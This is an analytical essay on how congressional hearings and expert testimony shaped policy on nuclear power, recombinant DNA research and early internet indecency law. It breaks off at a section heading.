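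In 1974 a House committee on reorganization, led by Richard Bolling, recommended taking civilian nuclear power away from the Joint Committee. The House did not go that far, but in October it gave its Interior Committee the job of continuously reviewing laws and programs on nonmilitary nuclear energy, including nuclear waste. Morris Udall, a Democrat from Arizona, used that authority to hold wide-ranging hearings on nuclear power in 1975. Late in 1974 Congress also passed a bill requiring the Joint Committee's members to report to their own chambers every year and to provide nuclear information to other committees. The Atomic Energy Commission told the White House that it had no objection, since the Joint Committee's many public hearings already served the purpose.

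That fall President Gerald Ford signed a law breaking up the Atomic Energy Commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and promotion. Critics had long called the Commission's double role a conflict of interest, and Senator Abraham Ribicoff had complained that it was hard to tell where the Commission ended and the industry began. But many supporters of nuclear power also wanted the split, so it was not a clear victory for the critics. Supporters expected a separate regulator to be quicker and more credible, and after the 1973 oil embargo they wanted one strong agency for energy research. President Nixon had proposed an energy research agency in 1973, and Chet Holifield, a former chairman of the Joint Committee and one of its most determined advocates of reactors, steered the bill through the House.

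In a 1976 study, Common Cause, a citizens' lobby, called the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy a "huckster" for the nuclear industry. Several of the committee's senators, including its chairman, John Pastore, retired or lost their seats that year. In January 1977 the House took away the committee's power over legislation, and in August both chambers voted to abolish it. According to the Congressional Research Service, newspapers attributed the House action to liberals who wanted to slow nuclear development and pay more attention to public health, the environment and the spread of weapons. The House divided responsibility for atomic energy among five committees, and the Senate divided its share among several more.

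### Counting hearings and coding their tone

Baumgartner and Jones (1991) quantified this history in *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*. To measure press attention, they counted the articles on civilian nuclear power listed each year in the *Readers' Guide to Periodical Literature*, an index of popular magazines. They coded the tone of each title by asking whether an industry leader would be pleased or unhappy to see it. A title promising cheap power would count as positive, one about leaking waste as negative, and one that gave no hint as neutral. For Congress, they used the Congressional Information Service's index of published hearings, recording which committee held each hearing and coding its subject in much the same way. They also gathered data on regulation and the stock market to see whether officials and investors changed their minds at about the same time.

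Attention to nuclear power grew in the 1950s, after President Eisenhower promoted peaceful uses of the atom, and most of it was favorable. Baumgartner and Jones call this kind of growth a "wave of enthusiasm," which helps an industry's supporters win friendly agencies and laws. Around the end of the 1960s, negative magazine titles overtook positive ones. Congressional hearings also multiplied, spread to more committees and became more critical, mostly in the early 1970s, after press coverage had begun to turn negative. Press coverage and hearings had therefore both changed well before the Three Mile Island accident. In Baumgartner and Jones's account, scientists' doubts, local opposition, press coverage and new committees reinforced one another until the old arrangement gave way. They did not conclude that magazines caused the hearings.

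They called the result "subsystem collapse", meaning a change in how an issue is organized that gives interests unfriendly to the industry a serious role in decisions, and they allowed for degrees of collapse. By this definition, the end of the Joint Committee is itself the collapse, so it can't also be evidence that the collapse had consequences, such as fewer reactors.

The coding has weaknesses too. An article's title is a rough guide to its content, and supporters may use a hearing on reactor safety to reassure people. Baumgartner and Jones (1991) treat press attention as dominated by one side of an issue at a time. A yearly balance of titles fits that idea but doesn't show how many readers changed their minds, and the tone of a hearing doesn't show what lawmakers believe. In *Nuclear Power Decision Makers Speak*, Lichter observed in 1983 that congressional and regulatory hearings had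 multiplied and become more critical, but he warned against assuming that the officials who made nuclear policy had become as wary as the public.

The average tone of hearings can change even when no one has been persuaded of anything. Suppose a friendly committee holds ten hearings a year, two of them critical. If new committees add ten hearings, eight of them critical, the critical share rises from 20 to 50 percent although the first committee has not changed. Something like this seems to have happened in Congress. Jones, Baumgartner and Talbert (1993), in *The Destruction of Issue Monopolies in Congress*, followed several issues through committee hearings and found that particular committees lean strongly to one side. New committees often claimed an issue once people had begun to describe it differently. The trends in tone and in the number of committees are therefore partly the same trend,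 so counting them as two pieces of evidence would be a mistake.

### How a chair claims another committee's subject

It is hard for one committee to take jurisdiction over bills from another, especially when a statute protects that jurisdiction, as one did for nuclear power. But a chair can hold a nonreferral hearing on almost anything related to the committee's existing work. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner (1995), in *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress*, argued that ambitious chairs use this freedom to stake a claim to future bills and to force a rival committee to act on something it would rather leave alone.

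To test the argument, Talbert and colleagues analyzed all committee hearings from 1945 to 1986 on drug abuse, nuclear power, pesticides and smoking, and interviewed committee staff. They found that jurisdiction over these issues changed considerably, both in hearings on bills and in hearings without them. Hearings without a referred bill, which they call nonlegislative, were particularly important when people were redefining an issue and when chairs were trying to claim part of another committee's jurisdiction.

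A chair first picks the part of the issue that falls within the committee's jurisdiction, such as water pollution from reactors for a committee on the environment, and invites witnesses whom the rival committee has ignored. Reporters get a story from the testimony, and colleagues hear a side of the subject that they hadn't heard before. The staff learn enough to draft a bill, which they can write to be mainly about pollution rather than atomic energy. When the bill comes up for referral, the chair can point to the hearings as proof of expertise. Meanwhile, the rival committee must hold its own hearings or look as if it has something to hide. Gofman and Tamplin's appearances before Muskie's subcommittee and then the Joint Committee follow this pattern closely, although they don't prove that Muskie wanted the Joint Committee's jurisdiction.

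In work published in the 1990s, the political scientist David King argued that committees gain lasting jurisdiction mostly through precedent. The chamber's parliamentarian sends a new kind of bill to one committee, and similar bills then follow it there. In his view, formal reforms of committee rules mostly ratify changes that have already happened. This explanation fits many issues better than one centered on hearings, since a hearing by itself never gives a committee the right to a bill. It fits nuclear power less well, because the 1946 law sent nuclear bills to the Joint Committee and so kept other committees from slowly building up precedents. Their chairs had little to work with except hearings and broader environmental laws.

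In the evidence from Talbert and colleagues, hearings may come before a change of jurisdiction without causing it, because a chair who expects to gain a subject has a reason to hold hearings on it. The interviews with staff can show that chairs intended to expand their jurisdiction, but they are weaker evidence that the expansion would have failed without the hearings.

### What an accident adds

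On March 28, 1979, a stuck valve and a series of operator errors let part of the fuel melt at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The plant released little radiation, but for several days officials gave contradictory accounts, and the governor advised pregnant women and young children nearby to leave. Committees in both chambers of Congress held hearings. State legislatures far from the plant also responded. In Nevada, a state assemblyman named Bedrosian sponsored a resolution asking Congress to stop building nuclear plants until someone could show that they were safer. Minutes from the Nevada Legislature for May 1979 show that he also worried that eastern politicians would now look for sites in thinly populated states such as Nevada.

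In his 1997 book *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared nuclear accidents with earthquakes, hurricanes and oil spills. He counted an event as a focusing event if it was sudden and fairly rare, did harm or revealed the possibility of greater harm, affected a particular place or group, and became known to officials and the public at about the same time. The last condition means that an industry can't prepare its account of an event before its critics hear about it. Birkland studied congressional hearings and testimony to find out who used such events and how.

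| Event | Who mobilizes and testifies | What the hearings are mostly about |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | Federal, state and local officials; few organized groups | Relief, forecasting and emergency response |
| Earthquake | Seismologists, engineers and science agencies | Research and safer buildings |
| Oil spill | Environmental and fishing interests against oil and shipping companies | Who pays, and how to prevent another spill |
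| Nuclear accident | Antinuclear groups and critical scientists against utilities and reactor makers, with regulators in between | Whether the plants and their regulators are safe |

Hurricanes do far more damage than Three Mile Island did, but there is no opponent to blame for them and no lobby demanding a different policy. Storm victims mostly want help. After an oil spill, environmental groups already have members, staff and proposals, and television can show dead birds. The *Exxon Valdez* spill of 1989 ended a deadlock over oil liability that had lasted more than a decade, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. Nuclear power has organized groups on both sides, but the harm from Three Mile Island was invisible and disputed. Critics could cite the melted fuel as evidence for their side, and the industry could cite the absence of deaths.

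Birkland's comparison suggests that an event helps groups most when they already exist and are losing. By 1979 the antinuclear groups had largely won access to Congress, so the Three Mile Island accident could help them less than the *Exxon Valdez* spill later helped environmental groups. The accident did change regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing new operating licenses for about a year, and Congress and the Commission tightened the requirements for emergency planning. But Birkland compared only four types of event, which is a small base for a general rule, and the United States has had only one commercial reactor accident on that scale.

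Accidents may also have less effect on opinion as time passes. Boscarino (2016) used a Marist Poll of 2,544 American adults to compare people who read a passage about nuclear power with people whose passage also mentioned Three Mile Island, Chernobyl or Fukushima. The reminders did not make attitudes significantly more negative. This is weak evidence about the effect of a new accident, because most people had probably already made up their minds about the old ones. But it suggests that a witness who mentions a famous disaster years later is unlikely to persuade many people with the comparison alone.

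### Did testimony change policy?

The simplest argument against the influence of testimony is that utilities had mostly stopped ordering reactors before Congress finished reorganizing itself. They ordered about 40 in 1973, four in 1975, and none after 1978, and they later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7 percent a year, but growth slowed sharply after the oil embargo. Construction took longer and cost more than planned, and high interest rates made each year of delay more expensive. Utilities spent more than $15 billion on reactors they never finished. On this account, the industry was already failing for economic reasons when Congress held the hearings of the late 1970s.

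Baumgartner and Jones's theory can explain part of the rise in nuclear power's costs. Costs rose partly because regulators demanded more safety equipment and paperwork, and regulators did so partly because witnesses, courts and the press had made the risks harder to ignore. If that's right, criticism took effect partly by raising costs. But technical reports had underestimated construction costs since the industry's early days, and would have been wrong even without new safety rules. The early promoters had also controlled most of the information, which made it easier to leave bad news out of the forecasts. Some of the overrun therefore resulted from this monopoly, and some had nothing to do with politics.

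France, like the United States, had to respond to the oil shock and the accident at Three Mile Island, but it cancelled only two reactors and came to generate more than 75 percent of its electricity from nuclear power. The United States never passed 20 percent in those years. France's strong central government and single state-owned utility gave opponents few places to appeal, which supports the idea that the number of venues matters. But France also had little oil, gas or cheap coal, and its utility built many copies of a few designs. Having one buyer and standard reactors would probably have lowered costs even if the French parliament had held dozens of hostile hearings.

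Courts and local groups were responsible for much of the change in the debate. Williams, in *Anti-Nuclear Protest in America*, separates opponents who worked through licensing hearings and statewide ballots from those who used nonviolent protest at the plants. The first group delayed plants directly, and the Calvert Cliffs ruling did more to slow licensing than any congressional hearing of the period. Neither group needed a committee chair's permission to act. Lawmakers and the activists who testified before them were apparently ahead of the public. In 1976 voters in seven states, including California, rejected proposals to restrict nuclear power, yet the House began dismantling the Joint Committee a few months later.

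Expert testimony made public doubts that had circulated inside laboratories and agencies, and it gave Muskie, Udall and others grounds to join the debate. It probably hastened the end of the Joint Committee, and it made regulators explain safety decisions they had once made among themselves. The evidence that it stopped companies from building reactors is much weaker, because the collapse in orders has good explanations that don't involve hearings.

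The Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee is a clearer test of what the new witnesses and committees changed, because Congress itself decided its fate. The Joint Committee had championed this federal project to build a reactor that would produce more fuel than it used. President Carter tried to cancel it in 1977, the year Congress abolished the committee, and opponents testified against it year after year. Congress kept funding the project and ended it only in 1983, after the estimated cost had multiplied several times and conservatives who objected to the spending had joined environmentalists in opposing it.

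## How scientists argued for governing themselves on genetic engineering

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA with enzymes and joining pieces from different organisms. They then put the combined molecule into a living cell, usually the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copies the new gene whenever it divides and may also make the protein the gene encodes.

The first warnings about recombinant DNA came from the biologists who did the experiments, so they had the first chance to define the danger and propose a remedy. Critics of nuclear power, by contrast, had to get past a committee devoted to the industry before Congress would listen to them. Members of Congress introduced about 16 bills to regulate recombinant DNA research in the late 1970s, and none became law.

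### From a pause to guidelines

In 1973 Maxine Singer, a biochemist at the National Institutes of Health, co-chaired a conference whose participants voted to warn the National Academy of Sciences about the new technique. The Academy set up a committee under Paul Berg of Stanford, which published a letter in July 1974 asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes the first as giving bacteria an antibiotic resistance gene that their species did not already have, and the second as linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. Because *E. coli*, the bacterium commonly used in these experiments, lives in the human intestine, the committee worried that an altered strain might escape and spread an untreatable infection or cancer.

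In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar, on the California coast, to decide how to resume genetic engineering experiments. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The precautions included physical containment, which meant special laboratories and equipment, and biological containment, which meant using bacteria so weakened that they should die outside the laboratory. The organizers limited the agenda to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes.

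Many people outside the meeting had those larger subjects in mind. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, the public often saw the research as the start of the human engineering that writers had predicted since the 1960s. Time's *Doomsday* reports that newspapers, which had mostly ignored the research, ran alarming headlines after Asilomar. Two months later, on April 22, 1975, Senator Edward Kennedy held the first congressional hearing on the subject. The Senate Labor and Public Welfare Committee's *Genetic engineering 1975* (1975) lists its purpose as examining the relationship between a free society and its scientists, a much broader question than laboratory containment. *Germ Line Gene Editing* quotes Kennedy's complaint that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy" and doing so in private. He proposed a national commission to study such advances. The Senate passed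 his bill in May 1976, but it died in the House.

NIH meanwhile turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed rules. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, sought comments from lawyers, ethicists and consumer advocates as well as biologists, and issued the guidelines on June 23, 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They prohibited some experiments, including any release of recombinant organisms into the environment, and set containment levels for the rest. Laboratories that broke them could lose their NIH grants, but a company that took no federal money could ignore them.

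Kennedy praised the guidelines and wrote to NIH that his subcommittee was ready to take "whatever actions are necessary" to get every laboratory to follow them. From then on, scientists who defended voluntary rules knew that Congress might replace those rules.

### A city holds its own hearings

On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on Harvard's plan to build a laboratory for the research. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, told the scientists to use ordinary language. "We don't understand your alphabet," he said, in a recording included in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk*. Mark Ptashne of Harvard defended the research, while his colleague Ruth Hubbard and Jonathan King of MIT opposed it. Singer came from NIH to explain the guidelines. Berg (1976) wrote to the council between its two hearings to argue that the research would transform biology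 and bring large benefits.

At the second hearing, in July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments in the guidelines' two highest containment classes, Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reported. It also asked for a citizens' board to study the matter. According to Sullivan (1976), the city manager was advised to fill the board with supporters and opponents of the research. He instead appointed residents with no background in biological research, including a nun who worked as a nurse and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company. The members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. In December they agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. The council adopted their recommendations in February 1977. It rejected Vellucci's proposal for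 a complete ban, Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

The Cambridge board accepted the biologists' account of the risk, but residents decided whether to accept the risk itself, and their decision became a city law that also covered private laboratories. Scientists worried less about the Cambridge rules than about hundreds of other towns writing their own. New York's legislature passed a restrictive bill in 1977, and the governor vetoed it only after biologists led by Norton Zinder of Rockefeller University lobbied hard, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015). Because rules could differ from place to place, many researchers found a federal law attractive, provided that it overrode local ones.

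### One chance in a million

Fredrickson chaired a committee of federal agencies that looked for an existing law that would cover private laboratories. In April 1977 he told Kennedy's subcommittee that the agencies had examined four, including the main laws on workplace safety and toxic chemicals. Fredrickson explained in *Summary Statement on Recombinant DNA Technology* (1977) that no law or combination of laws would clearly cover all the research. The agencies therefore recommended a new law under which the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare would license laboratories and register projects. Joseph Califano, the department's secretary, asked Congress for federal restrictions at the same hearing.

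Fredrickson had already defended the plan on March 17 before the House Subcommittee on Health and the Environment (1977), chaired by Paul Rogers of Florida. His toughest questioner was Richard Ottinger of New York, who had written a bill with Senator Dale Bumpers that would make laboratories pay for any harm they caused, even if they were not at fault. Fredrickson's committee opposed this because universities might have to stop their research if they could not get insurance. Ottinger said that two MIT biologists had told the subcommittee the research should not go forward, and that he was considering a moratorium.

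Ottinger then asked for the odds that the research would produce a strain dangerous to people or to the plants they depend on. Fredrickson said he could not give accurate odds but, when pressed for a range, offered a personal opinion of one in a million. He called the guidelines "overkill", and thought that appropriate because he might be wrong. Nobody had the data to calculate such a number, but his estimate changed the question from whether the public had agreed to take a risk to how large the risk was, which biologists were the best people to answer.

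Fredrickson also told Ottinger that he had heard many "opinions, concerns and anxieties" about the guidelines but no substantial scientific argument that they were inadequate. By that standard, objecting that nobody had consulted the public did not count as an argument. When Tim Lee Carter of Kentucky asked about cloning human beings, Fredrickson said that confusing recombinant DNA with "so-called genetic engineering" was a "dangerous distortion." He was right about the technology of 1977, since researchers were altering bacteria, but his answer also removed from discussion what many people feared most.

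Singer made the same separation more carefully when a House science subcommittee opened its own hearings on March 29. In a talk included in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), she treated the matter as a problem of safety and proposed that society discuss the ethics of future uses separately, with many more people taking part. She argued that scientists could take responsibility for how others used their knowledge only after they had acquired it. She called predictions of certain disaster as misleading as promises that nothing could go wrong. She also wanted enforceable rules for private laboratories.

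Of the ten witnesses on the first two days of these hearings, at least three opposed the research or wanted much tighter limits on it: the Nobel laureate George Wald of Harvard, Ethan Signer of MIT and Liebe Cavalieri of the Sloan-Kettering Institute. A paper in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) also disputed the promised benefits, arguing that cleaning up carcinogens would do more against cancer than gene research would. The witnesses disagreed about the danger, but nearly all of them were biologists or ran biological laboratories, and no one on those two days represented the people who lived near the laboratories or cleaned them. The subcommittee's chair, Ray Thornton, devoted a session of the House Committee on Science and Technology to ethics in September, after the main arguments over the bills had taken shape.

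### Scientists organize against the bills

Kennedy's subcommittee rewrote the administration's bill during the spring. It moved authority from the health department to a new national commission of 11 members, six of whom had to be non-biologists, according to Fields in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. The commission would license and inspect laboratories. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an attack on the bill, emphasized its fines of up to $10,000 a day for each violation. The rewritten bill also gave local governments more freedom to set stricter rules, although a federal law had appealed to researchers as protection from city councils.

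Scientists' opposition to legislation was quick and well organized. Harlyn Halvorson, president of the American Society for Microbiology, led a campaign against the Senate version, although he accepted that some legislation might be reasonable. At the 1977 meeting of the conference that had produced the first warning, 137 participants signed a letter opposing restrictive legislation. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed the 1974 letter, now campaigned against any law, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts. Lederberg (1977), a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, warned senators that their plans endangered scientific freedom.

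Universities had their own lobbyists. Harvard, which Congress was proposing to regulate, supported Rogers's House bill until an amendment weakened its language overriding local rules. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reported that Harley Staggers, who chaired the full House commerce committee, then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement.

The language of the debate also changed. In 1975 Kennedy had asked whether scientists were entitled to make decisions for everyone else. By late 1977 Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, was arguing to a Senate subcommittee that the First Amendment protected scientific research. Fredrickson thought this argument was hopeless and had already abandoned it in public. But lawmakers now had to answer the charge that regulation was censorship, as well as the charge that it was unnecessary.

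### New evidence between the hearings

The lobbying worked partly because new evidence favored the scientists. In April 1977 Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama told Fredrickson in an open letter that he now considered experiments with the standard weakened strain, *E. coli* K12, practically harmless to the public. His change of mind was more persuasive than Watson's because he had earlier wanted a broader pause, had developed one of the disabled strains, and had testified to Thornton's subcommittee two weeks before the letter.

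In June, specialists in infectious disease met to review the evidence on K12. They concluded that inserting DNA into it in the laboratory could not turn it into an epidemic germ, and they heard about tests in which the bacteria failed to establish themselves in human volunteers. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported the conclusion while the bills were still under consideration. The conclusion addressed the most frightening scenario, an epidemic. It was less informative about whether K12 could pass a plasmid to a hardier strain, or whether a worker could be harmed without starting an epidemic, and it did not cover experiments in other organisms.

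In September, Stanley Cohen of Stanford, one of the inventors of the technique, circulated results showing that bacteria could join foreign DNA to a plasmid inside a living cell. Opponents of the bills used his results to argue that such combinations had long occurred in nature, so the research posed no new kind of risk. Critics replied that Cohen had used unusual laboratory conditions and had shown only that the process was possible, not that it was common.

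That month Kennedy put off action on his bill, saying the evidence had changed since his committee approved it. In October, a signer of the 1974 letter wrote that three years of experience had changed his assessment too. Most witnesses who revised their estimates had a professional interest in the result, but they were not necessarily wrong. The infectious disease specialists, who had less at stake, reached a similar conclusion about epidemics.

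A November hearing set back self-regulation. Senator Adlai Stevenson III questioned Fredrickson about a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, where researchers had put an insulin gene into a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with another plasmid, but the university's safety committee did not learn of the episode for months, and NIH learned of it from a journalist at *Science*. Stevenson warned the scientists that they would be to blame if their colleagues became subject to a law.

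### Why no law passed

Burke Zimmerman, a House staff member who helped write the bills, described the impasse early in 1978 in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memo on a new version. He wrote that Congress, the White House and NIH had never disagreed that the safety standards should be the NIH guidelines. The 1977 bills stalled over administrative detail, in committee sessions where members offered amendment after amendment. He blamed many of the scientists' objections on a misunderstanding of administrative law. Zimmerman had reason to defend the bills, but he was right about the standards. The scientists had settled the substance of the rules before Congress took them up, and the fight was over who would enforce them.

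Xconomy gives another cause, hostility between Staggers and Rogers, the House committee and subcommittee chairs. That may help explain why legislation failed in 1977, but it cannot explain the failure in 1978, when the two men sponsored Zimmerman's bill together. That bill was much milder. It would have lasted two years, set a $5,000 civil penalty and created a commission that could only study the subject. Fredrickson called it the most promising solution yet, and it still failed. Zimmerman expected the hardest fight to be over local rules, with universities lobbying for a strong federal override and environmental groups lobbying against one. By then many legislators also thought the danger was smaller than they had believed in 1976. Without an accident to restore the urgency, supporters of the bill had little to help them overcome either problem.

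The threat of a law encouraged voluntary compliance, which made a law look less necessary. The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association adopted the guidelines as its own standard while the bills were pending. *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977) states that all the drug companies a trade magazine contacted that year reported complying voluntarily. Witnesses could then cite that compliance as a reason not to legislate. After Stevenson's hearing, Fredrickson resolved to tighten enforcement. He thought that without a mild federal law within six months, the government might have to give up on self-regulation. Congress never passed one, but in December 1978 NIH revised the guidelines, relaxing many of the containment requirements, while Califano added more outsiders to the committee that advised on them.

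The threat of legislation was probably not the main reason university scientists complied, since NIH could take away their grants. The threat better explains what companies did. It worked only because Congress depended on the people it wanted to regulate. Members had no independent way to estimate the risk, and the biologists who could were mostly doing the research or hoping to. Some also had a financial interest, such as Herbert Boyer, a co-inventor of the technique, who had helped found Genentech in 1976.

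### Biotechnology without a committee of its own

Without a new law, biotechnology had no obvious home in Congress. *Structure and Opportunity* (Sheingate 2006) uses congressional hearings to measure which committees paid attention to it over a 30-year period. Committees with broad jurisdictions held more hearings on biotechnology than committees with narrow ones. A broad committee can more easily connect a new subject to something it already handles. The size of the effect varied widely, even within biotechnology, so a broad jurisdiction did not guarantee attention. Sheingate concludes that attention depends on how well an issue fits the opportunities that committee boundaries create. A 2005 version of the paper found the strongest effects in biomedical research, which includes stem cells, cloning and access to genetic information.

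Sheingate's other study, *Promotion Versus Precaution* (2006), helps explain why US policy promoted genetically modified crops but treated stem cells and cloning with caution. It found that hearings on different biotechnology products went to different kinds of committee, gave different weight to risks and benefits, and involved different patterns of interest-group activity. This supports the idea that venue and frame reinforce each other, although hearings alone cannot show which came first. Congress did take up the moral questions that Singer wanted to postpone, but mostly in relation to human embryos. It usually treated crops as a matter of farming and trade.

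In 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided the field among existing agencies. The Food and Drug Administration took food and drugs, the Agriculture Department took plants and plant pests, and the Environmental Protection Agency took pesticides and certain microbes. Its central principle was that regulators should judge a product by its characteristics, whatever technique had produced it. In 1977 Fredrickson's committee had concluded that existing laws did not clearly cover the field, but nine years later the executive branch decided that they were mostly enough and proceeded without a new statute. By then the questions had shifted from laboratory research to commercial products, over which the agencies had stronger powers. Each agency then reported mainly to its own committees in Congress.

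### Was self-regulation justified?

Supporters point out that the feared epidemics never came. *Pathogen Security* presents the episode as a precedent for other risky research, because scientists avoided restrictive legislation by acting first and kept rules they could update as evidence came in. In experiments reported in 1979, mice that swallowed *E. coli* carrying the DNA of a mouse tumor virus did not become infected, and NIH continued to relax the guidelines in the following years. Containment levels written into a statute would have been harder to change.

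The absence of harm is limited evidence that the research was safe, because it could also mean that the precautions worked. Stronger evidence is that nothing went wrong after NIH loosened the rules and many more laboratories took up the technique. This suggests that the original estimates of the danger were too high, which supports the scientists on laboratory safety but does not settle whether they should have been the ones to decide.

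Critics say that self-regulation kept other questions out of public decisions. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* describes American regulators as cooperating with industry while outside groups had little access to policymaking. Ottinger's bill had raised the questions of who should own patents on the research and who should pay for accidents. The guidelines dealt with containment, and once most lawmakers accepted that containment was adequate, those questions dropped out of the debate along with the bills, without anyone having to suppress them.

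Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that local rules in the Boston area did not hinder research and enabled the commercial biotechnology industry, which is now more concentrated there than anywhere else in the world. Companies knew what Cambridge required, and residents had already had their say. If Scheffler is right, binding rules and public consent did not threaten research as the scientists had feared, or restrain the industry as the critics had expected.

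## How child protection became the main issue for the early internet

Senators voted to regulate the internet before they had heard from experts. In June 1995 the Senate voted 84 to 16 to make it a crime to make "indecent" material available to minors online, and a Senate committee heard its first witnesses on the subject nearly six weeks later. By contrast, biologists had proposed safety rules for recombinant DNA before Congress held a hearing on it.

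Pornography was one of several ways to frame the internet in the 1990s. Police and intelligence officials worried that encryption would hide criminals' messages, and privacy advocates objected to how much personal data companies were collecting. Lawmakers in both parties and business executives saw a growing industry that regulation could stifle, and they used its growth mainly to argue against remedies that others proposed.

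### The Senate votes first

Senator James Exon, a Democrat from Nebraska, introduced the Communications Decency Act in February 1995 to extend rules written for pornographic telephone services to computer networks. Condon's *Communications Decency Act (1996)* reports that Exon sponsored the first version without hearings and with little discussion in committee. A revised version set fines of up to $100,000 and prison terms of up to two years for knowingly making indecent material available to anyone under 18. Exon wanted to attach it to a large bill rewriting telecommunications law, but the Commerce Committee's chair, Larry Pressler, planned to have the Senate set it aside.

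Exon changed the outcome with a blue folder of printouts. He had asked a friend to download some of the crudest images available online, and he invited colleagues to look at them at his desk on the Senate floor. This account comes from a *Time* cover story by Philip Elmer-DeWitt, which *Cyberporn* (Grassley, 1995) reprints in the *Congressional Record*. C-SPAN carried the debate live, and few senators wanted to cast a vote that an opponent could later call pro-pornography. The printouts proved that such images existed, but not how common they were or how easily a child could find them, and senators had no witness to ask.

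Senators were also ahead of public opinion. In a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans that month, 42 percent favored government control of sexual content on computer networks, similar to the Federal Communications Commission's control of broadcasting, and 48 percent opposed it.

The legal dispute was about the word "indecent." The Constitution does not protect obscene material, and federal law already banned distributing it, along with child pornography. The Justice Department had not asked for a new law. Exon's bill also covered indecent material, which is a looser category that can include nudity and swearing, and adults have a right to it. This newest part of the bill was therefore the most likely to restrict lawful speech.

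### The Rimm study

The *Time* story appeared on June 26, twelve days after the vote. Its main source was a forthcoming article in the *Georgetown Law Journal* by Marty Rimm, who had done the research as an electrical engineering undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon. Rimm claimed that his was the first systematic study of pornography on the "information superhighway."

Rimm used two sets of data. The larger came from adult bulletin board systems, private computers that customers dialed into by telephone and usually paid to use. His team collected 917,410 file listings from about 100 of these systems, wrote software to sort the files by their written descriptions, and checked the descriptions against about 10,000 images. The smaller set came from Usenet, a collection of public discussion groups that people could read over the internet. Rimm estimated what share of the images posted there was pornographic.

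*Time* reported the two results in consecutive sentences, and Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, combined them on the Senate floor the same day. He said that 83.5 percent of 900,000 images were pornographic and that "these are all on the Internet." In July the newspaper column *Talking Back to Time*, by Rosenberg (1995), described what critics had found when they read the study itself.

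| Rimm's figure | What it measured | How others used it |
|---|---|---|
| 917,410 items | Files on adult bulletin boards, which were not part of the internet | Grassley described them as images on the internet |
| 83.5 percent | Pornographic share of the pictures in Usenet groups that carried images | Grassley applied it to all 917,410 items |
| 3 percent | Share of all Usenet messages that were pornographic images | Time reported it, but well below the larger numbers |
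| 9 of 11,576 | Websites with R- or X-rated images | Time left it out |

Usenet made up about 11.5 percent of internet traffic, so 3 percent of its messages would be about 0.3 percent of the total. Rimm argued for 2.5 percent because image files are large. Both figures are far below 83.5 percent. Even *Cyberporn study*, a critical article in Columbia University's magazine 21stC, wrongly traced the 83.5 percent to the bulletin boards.

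Experts could have caught these problems earlier if they had been able to read the study. Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, describes in *JournoPorn* (Godwin 1995) how Elmer-DeWitt called him for comment a week before publication. Godwin warned him about the methods and asked to see the article. Elmer-DeWitt replied that under an exclusive arrangement, nobody outside Time and the journal could read it before publication. A Time reporter also interviewed Donna Hoffman, a Vanderbilt professor who studied internet use, but Elmer-DeWitt later discounted her criticism, partly because she had not seen the study. Law students edit the journal without peer review, so the study reached the Senate without approval from any specialist in the field.

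After the article was published, Godwin sent copies to researchers. Hoffman and her colleague Thomas Novak wrote a long rebuttal, *A Detailed Analysis of the Conceptual, Logical, and Methodological Flaws* (Hoffman and Novak 1995). Godwin mainly objected that a sample of businesses selling pornography cannot show what people do on computer networks in general. Rosenberg's column ran only ten days after the *Time* story, and *Time* acknowledged the controversy within three weeks. But Grassley had repeated the mistake in the Senate within a few hours, and ABC's *Nightline* featured the study the next evening.

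Grassley had planned to have Rimm testify at a Judiciary Committee hearing in July. According to 21stC, he took Rimm off the witness list after the announcement of a formal investigation into whether Rimm and his faculty advisers had broken academic and ethical rules. An EFF newsletter reported a widespread belief that Rimm's critics had got him removed. Both accounts can be true, since the criticism probably prompted the investigation.

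The study cannot explain the Senate vote, which came first. In *Finding Marty Rimm*, Elmer-DeWitt (2015) calls his cover story by far the worst he ever wrote, and recalls that Exon had looked through a folder of Rimm's findings before sponsoring the Act. His 1995 article says instead that a friend of Exon's downloaded the images, and it is the better evidence because he wrote it at the time. In the weeks after the vote, the study provided a statistic in support of Grassley's separate bill, and Ralph Reed of the Christian Coalition used it to argue that online pornography was spreading and getting worse.

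Officials had also paid attention to an earlier survey by Rimm. In high school he had reported that 64 percent of 1,120 students at his school had gambled in Atlantic City's casinos. The casinos objected to his methods, but New Jersey raised its gambling age from 18 to 21.

### Witnesses after the vote

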